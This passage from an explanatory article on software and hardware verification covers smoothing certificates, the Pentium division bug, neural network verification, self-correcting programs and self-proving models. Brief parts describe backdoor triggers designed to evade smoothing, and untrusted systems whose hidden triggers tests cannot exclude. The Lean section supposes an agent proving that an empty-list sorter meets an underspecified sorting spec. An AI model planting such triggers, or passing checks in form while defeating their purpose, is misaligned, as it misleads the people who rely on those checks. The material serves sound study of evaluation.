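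The certificate also doesn't mean the answer is correct. If the smoothed classifier mistakes a cat for a dog, it may have a valid certificate that it will make the same mistake for every similar image. Each certificate covers only small changes to the pixel values of one image, and rotating a photograph slightly can change them by much more. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that smoothing also neutralises backdoors that rely on small changes to the input, but an attacker who knows the noise level can design a trigger that needs a larger change.

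Computation is another limitation. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, note that accurate certificates typically take 10,000 to 100,000 runs per image, and that certified accuracy drops sharply unless the network has trained on noisy images. Their method approximates the network's response to noise with a linear formula, which cuts computation nearly tenfold. They argue that the guarantee still holds, but their confidence limit covers only the error from sampling the approximation, not the difference between the approximation and the network.

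*LipNeXt* (2026), which presents networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound, objects that smoothing certificates are only probabilistic and argues that an error rate of up to 0.1% is unacceptable where security is critical. But when all the noisy copies agree, evaluators can lower the chance of a false certificate from one in 1,000 to one in a billion with only three times as many runs and still certify the same distance. The chance never reaches zero, so a user who needs certainty still needs a network with a proven bound.

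### What an evaluator may claim

The exact wording matters, because small changes can turn a justified claim into an unjustified one. For example, "the classifier is certified" could mean that its answers are stable or that they are right. These statements go as far as each kind of evidence allows:

| Evidence | Justified claim |
|---|---|
| n independent random tests with no failures | "With 95% confidence, the failure rate is below 3/n for inputs drawn from the distribution we tested." |
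| The same tests, when use may differ from testing | "If no input is more than k times as frequent in use as in our tests, the failure rate in use is below 3k/n, with 95% confidence." |
| An adversarial search with no failures | "This search method found no failures with this budget. We give no bound on the failure rate." |
| A test of every input in a set | "The system is right on every input in this set, provided that our reference answers are right and the system does not change." |
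| Tests within a tolerance t, plus a proven Lipschitz bound L on the system and on the correct output | "At every input within distance r of one we tested, the error is at most t + 2Lr." |
| A smoothing certificate for one image | "The smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every image within distance R of this one. The chance that our procedure issues a false certificate is at most 0.1%. We do not claim that the answer is right." |
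| Tests of a system from an untrusted supplier | "We found no hidden trigger. Our tests cannot show that there is none." |

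## What can guarantee correctness where sampling cannot?

Random tests leave some inputs untried, so they cannot guarantee that a program is correct on every input. A tester may be able to get that guarantee by running every input or by proving that none fails. If neither is feasible, a user can sometimes check each answer before relying on it, or even get the right answer from a program that is wrong on that input.

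### Running every input

A function that takes one single-precision number has only 2^32 possible inputs, or about 4.3 billion. Oil Shell's test file *float_test.cc* contains a loop that compares a function's results with those of a reference function on all of them. According to a comment in the file, such a test takes 12 minutes on a single thread. At that speed, testing a function of one double-precision number would take 98,000 years, and testing a function of two would take about 2 × 10^24 years.

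Knowing the design can reduce the number of cases an exhaustive test must cover. The exponents play no part in the Pentium's division bug, so a tester could vary only the fractions. In single precision that leaves 2^46 pairs, or 70 trillion. A hundred Pentiums, each doing two million divisions a second, would test them all in four days. They would have found the bug, because by Pratt's count 1,738 of these pairs give a wrong single-precision quotient. In double precision the same hundred chips would need about 3 × 10^15 years.

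This shortcut relies on an argument about exponents, which could be wrong. The test also needs a reference that doesn't share the function's mistakes, and it covers only what the tester varies. Running every multiplication on a cool 386 would not have shown what happens when the chip is warm.

### Proving a division table right

A proof can cover more inputs than anyone could test. For the Pentium's division method, the main thing to prove is that the remainder always stays between -8/3 and 8/3 of the divisor. The first remainder is in this range, so if every step that starts in range also ends in range, the remainder stays in range for every pair of operands.

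Each step uses one table entry, so a program can check the entries one at a time. For example, one entry covers divisors from 1.4375 to 1.5 and a remainder that the chip reads as 3.875, which means the true remainder is at least 3.875. If the entry is 2, the next remainder is 4 × (remainder − 2 × divisor), which stays in range. If the entry is 0, as in the flawed table, the next remainder is at least 15.5, though the limit is 4. A program could therefore have rejected the flawed table with 2,048 small checks instead of 10^31 divisions.

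Edelman describes a checker of this kind by the computer scientist Randal Bryant. It uses binary decision diagrams, which represent a logical condition as a flowchart of questions about single bits. They resemble the diagrams behind the learned processor, except that the checker merges two branches only if they are identical, not if they just agree on some samples. If the diagram for "the remainder leaves its range" shrinks to a constant 0, no input can make the remainder leave its range.

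Edelman adds that it isn't obvious whether Bryant's checker would have worked directly on the Pentium. A few entries near the bottom of the chip's table look wrong but are harmless because no division reaches them. A checker that doesn't account for this may reject a good table. Someone therefore has to establish which entries are unreachable, and a mistaken belief about this may have caused the bug. The safe course is to have the computer check that part of the proof too.

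### Comparing two circuits

Engineers often want to prove that a new circuit does the same as an older or simpler one. In equivalence checking, they use a SAT solver to search for an input that makes the two circuits' outputs differ. If the solver proves there is none, the circuits give the same output for every input. For the equality circuit that always outputs 0, the solver would soon return a pair such as 5 and 5.

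The amount of computation a proof needs depends heavily on the circuit. Decision diagrams for an adder stay small if the bits come in a suitable order, but for a multiplier they grow exponentially with the length of the numbers. Knowledge (XXG), a mirror of Wikipedia, reports that the Pentium bug prompted researchers in 1996 to develop word-level model checking, which can handle the Pentium's type of division. It also reports that Intel went on to use formal verification extensively. This led to the proof attempt that exposed the Pentium 4's multiplier bug before manufacture.

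*QiMeng-TheoremV* (2026), from the project behind the learned processors, notes that the classic proofs for floating-point hardware either covered only the high-level algorithm or took months to years of manual work. Its system translates a circuit into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and has AI agents write the proof. It proved that floating-point and matrix units from manufactured chips match their reference models. It also found that PicoRV32, a small RISC-V processor, violates the specification of the FENCE instruction, which controls the order of memory accesses.

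### Proofs written by AI

Software proofs now take much less human effort as well. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan (2026) gave whole lemmas to a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.7 and let it choose its own approach. The lemmas came from software projects with proofs in Coq, a proof language similar to Lean. The agent proved every lemma without help from a Coq expert, including all 318 in the reglang project, where earlier language-model provers had proved barely one in eight. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents write a faster version of an existing program and a proof that the two are equivalent.

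Lean's kernel, a small program, checks each step of a proof and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. A language model that is wrong on half its attempts can therefore still produce a proof with no errors. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) finds the same division of labour in hardware, where language models suggest parts of a proof and conventional tools provide the guarantee.

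But the kernel checks only that the proof establishes the stated theorem. Suppose the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and an agent could prove that it does. The specification should also require the output to contain the same items as the input. *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) describes a project in which Claude wrote some of the proofs, and leaves the human reviewer only the job of checking that the theorems express what people meant. This check is easy for division, because the rule for the correct quotient fits on one line.

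### Verifying a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function, so a program can prove things about it. For example, a tiny network might take a number x between −1 and 1. One hidden unit outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. A second outputs −x if x is negative and 0 otherwise. The network adds the two outputs, and we want to prove that the result never exceeds 1.5.

Bound propagation computes a range for each unit in turn. Both hidden units lie between 0 and 1, so it bounds their sum between 0 and 2. This range is too loose to settle the question because it doesn't reflect that the two units can't both be positive. The verifier therefore branches into two cases. If x is at most 0, the first unit is 0 and the sum is at most 1. If x is positive, the second unit is 0 and the sum is again at most 1. Together, the cases prove that the sum is at most 1 for all of the infinitely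 many inputs.

If k units could each be on or off, there may be 2^k branches. Good verifiers avoid most of them by splitting only where it helps and by tracking formulas instead of plain ranges, which gives tighter bounds.

An annual competition shows how far this goes. It grew from 25 sets of problems in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, to 30 in 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. These are some of the networks:

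| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated quadrotor | 275 | The controller keeps the craft stable |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | The answer is the same throughout a region of embeddings |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The turn advice meets set requirements over ranges of five measurements |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The answer survives a change of up to 1/255 in every pixel value |
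| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The answer survives changes to between one pixel and all of them |

The 94% score applies to problems that people chose for a competition with time limits. In a separate test on 60,000 problems, α,β-CROWN timed out on 5%, even with 1,000 seconds for each. On the hardest of the six networks, it timed out on 14%. That network classified 85% of unaltered images correctly, but the verifier could certify only 60%. The vision transformers have two or three layers and classify about 60% of images correctly. Today's language models have billions of parameters, so proofs about a whole language model remain far off.

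The right-hand column of the table matters more than the sizes. Engineers can write the requirements for the quadrotor and the collision system as inequalities. Nobody has a formula for "this photograph shows a cat", so for image classifiers the verifier proves only that small changes to the image don't change the answer, which may still be wrong.

The sentence classifier shows how much a substitute specification can leave out. Its designers wanted the answer to stay the same under any rewording that keeps the meaning. For each sentence, they generated rewordings, converted each one into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contains them all. The verifier tries to prove that the answer is the same everywhere in the box. A rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

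Verifiers can have bugs too. Ladner and colleagues recorded one incorrect result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and 955 for an early prototype. The organisers include artificial problems with known answers to catch such errors. Many verifiers also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but the real network rounds its numbers, so an answer very close to a boundary can differ from the proven one. The organisers' long-term goal is for verifiers to output proofs that another program can check. Such proofs would matter more as AI writes the verifiers. Claude wrote most of Vibecheck, which came second after two months of development and had no recorded incorrect results.

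### Checking each answer

If a whole system cannot be proved correct, a user may still be able to check each of its answers. In *Reflections on the Pentium division bug*, Blum and Wasserman (1996) proposed building such checkers into hardware and software. They specified checkers and correctors for multiplication and division that would catch an arithmetic error whatever its cause, including a fault that develops after years of use.

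The obvious way to check a division is to multiply the quotient by the divisor and compare the product with the dividend. For 4195835/3145727, the flawed Pentium's product is 256 too small. The check requires no knowledge of why the chip fails or on which inputs, and it warns the user every time a bad input comes up.

When failures are rare, recovering from them also adds little running time. Suppose redoing a failed division by a safe method takes 1,000 times as long as an ordinary division. At one failure in 9 billion divisions, this adds about one part in 9 million to the running time. With Pratt's whole numbers from 1 to 100, each reduced by a millionth, at least one division in 400 fails, so the results are still correct but the running time grows by 250% or more.

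A checker needs an exact test of correctness, which can be awkward to define even for division. In *A New Hardware/Software Pentium FDIV Workaround*, Moler (1994) explains why he gave up his first plan, which was to multiply the quotient by the divisor and accept the quotient if the difference from the dividend was small. A correct quotient is usually rounded, so the difference is rarely zero, and it was very hard to define "small" so that only correctly rounded quotients would pass.

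### Steering around the Pentium's bad divisors

Moler, Coe and the Norwegian programmer Terje Mathisen instead made use of what they knew about the bug. Their method, which Pratt calls the Mathisen-Moler workaround, tests the divisor before the chip divides:

1. Read the first eight bits after the divisor's binary point.
2. If they match none of five dangerous patterns, divide as usual.
3. If they match one, multiply both numbers by 15/16 and then divide, using the chip's 80-bit format.
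4. Round the quotient to the original precision.

Multiplying the dividend and divisor by 15/16 leaves the quotient unchanged but moves the divisor away from the patterns that can trigger the error. The divisor 3145727, scaled to 1.4999995, matches the third pattern. Multiplying it by 15/16 gives a value just below 1.40625, which matches none. Moler had first proposed multiplying by 3/4, but that gives 1.1249996, which matches the first pattern. MathWorks states that for single- and double-precision numbers, the extra bits of the 80-bit format make the result bit-for-bit identical to that of a chip without the bug.

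Mathisen measured 40 clock cycles for a plain division. On a flawed chip, a division with the test took 58 cycles, or 64 if it needed rescaling. On a corrected chip, which could skip most of the work, the same division took 44.

The guarantee depends on the list of patterns covering every divisor that can fail. The first version rescaled a divisor only if one of five four-bit patterns was followed by eight 1s. A day after publishing it, Mathisen reported that Coe and his colleague Peter Tang wanted to rescale more divisors, because they couldn't prove that all the others were safe. Coe and Tang later proved that every failure needs at least six 1s in those positions, so the first version might have missed some dangerous divisors. The version that MathWorks describes looks for only four 1s, so it covers every case in the proof, but it rescales about 2% of divisors, nearly all of them unnecessarily.

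### Self-correction

The workaround requires knowing where a program fails. For some functions, though, a user can get the right answer on every input knowing only how often the program fails on random inputs.

Let f be a linear function, which means that f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b) for all a and b. The inputs are the whole numbers from 0 to N − 1, and sums wrap around at N, as hours do on a clock. A program P is supposed to compute f but is wrong on a fraction e of the inputs. To find f(x), the user draws a random number r, with every value equally likely, and computes

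P(x + r) − P(r).

If P is right both times, the result is f(x + r) − f(r), which equals f(x). The number r is uniformly random, so P is wrong on it with probability e. The number x + r is uniformly random too, because adding a fixed x only shifts the values around the clock. P is therefore also wrong on x + r with probability e. The chance that at least one of the two is wrong is at most e + e, so for every x the answer is wrong with probability at most

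2e.

Take f(x) = 7x with N = 1,000, with answers that also wrap around at 1,000. Suppose P returns 0 for the ten inputs from 250 to 259 and is right everywhere else, so e is 1%. The correct value of f(253) is 1,771 − 1,000 = 771, but P always returns 0. If the user draws r = 618, then P(871) − P(618) = 97 − 326 = −229, which wraps around to 771. The method fails only if r or 253 + r is between 250 and 259, which happens for 20 of the 1,000 values of r, or 2%.

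Repeating the calculation with fresh random numbers and taking the majority answer makes errors much rarer. A majority of three fails only if at least two of the draws fail, which has a probability of 0.12% here. With eleven draws, the probability of failure is about one in 37 million.

The clustering of the failures makes no difference to self-correction. P's ten bad inputs are adjacent, and a user who needs only f(253) would get a wrong answer from P every time. With self-correction, each input P receives is uniformly random, whatever the user asked for, so P receives 253 only by chance. The remaining risk comes from the random draws, which an opponent who chooses x can't influence.

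This also removes the usual gap between testing and use. Suppose P passes three million uniformly random tests without an error, which gives 95% confidence that e is below one in a million. If so, then for any input, however it was chosen, a single draw is wrong at most two times in a million, and a majority of three at most about once in 80 billion. Sampling alone could never support that claim, because it takes the identity to connect the tested inputs to all the others.

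Multiplication has a similar identity. With random r and s,

xy = (x + r)(y + s) − (x + r)s − r(y + s) + rs.

Each of the four products on the right has uniformly random factors, so the answer is wrong with probability at most 4e. The additions and subtractions must be reliable, however, so a faulty adder can't correct itself this way. Floating-point results also need more care, because rounding makes the identities only approximate.

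Self-correction can work even for a program that is usually wrong. The discrete logarithm problem is to find the exponent a for which g^a equals a given number b, where the arithmetic wraps around at a prime. *Towards P≠NP from Extended Frege lower bounds* (2023) describes how to turn a circuit that solves a fraction p of the inputs into one that solves every input with probability at least p. The new circuit multiplies b by g^r for a random r, runs the old circuit on the result and subtracts r from the answer. The user can check each answer by raising g to that power, and can try new values of r until the answer is correct. A circuit that was right on just 1% of inputs would solve any input in at most 100 attempts on average.

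No such identity is known for recognising images. Adding random pixel values to a photograph of a cat produces noise, and a network's answers for the noise don't help identify the cat. Mirroring or cropping the photograph usually preserves the right answer, but also the photograph's peculiarities. A mirrored chest X-ray of a collapsed lung without a drain still shows no drain, so the network that relied on drains may well miss the collapse again. Paraphrasing a question for a language model has the same weakness.

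### Models that prove their own answers

A model can at least learn to supply evidence that a checker can use. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, call a model self-proving if it usually gives a right answer and a proof that a fixed verifier accepts. People write the verifier by hand. For every input, it must accept some proof of the right answer. Its probability of accepting any wrong answer must be small, whatever proof it receives and however much computing power went into producing that proof.

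For a model that writes Lean proofs, for example, the success rate is an average over a distribution of inputs, but the protection against wrong answers holds for each input.

Amit and colleagues tested the idea on greatest common divisors. For 252 and 198 the answer is 18, and a proof consists of the numbers 4 and −5, since 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. The verifier checks this sum and checks that 18 divides both numbers. No wrong answer can pass both checks, because any common divisor of 252 and 198 must also divide 4 × 252 − 5 × 198, and so can't be larger than 18.

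They trained small transformers on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested them on 1,000 new pairs:

| Training | Right answers | Right answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | None attempted |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers and proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

In the reinforcement learning stage, the model wrote its own proofs and learned only from those that the verifier accepted. This needed no example proofs but took four million training steps, compared with 100,000 for the other methods. The intermediate steps came from Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to find the proof. The models also proved answers for some pairs that need more steps than the training examples showed, so they hadn't merely learned to copy the algorithm.

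The first model is the most accurate, but its user can't tell which two answers in a thousand are wrong. The last model is wrong more often, yet its user can discard the 4% of answers without a valid proof and rely completely on the rest. Most of the discarded answers are right, so the user loses some useful work. If the model always failed on one slice of inputs, users in that slice would get no accepted answers rather than wrong ones.

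Each of these models handles a single task, and Amit and colleagues leave to future work a general model that can satisfy many verifiers. The method also works only where someone can write a verifier, which again requires an exact definition of a right answer.
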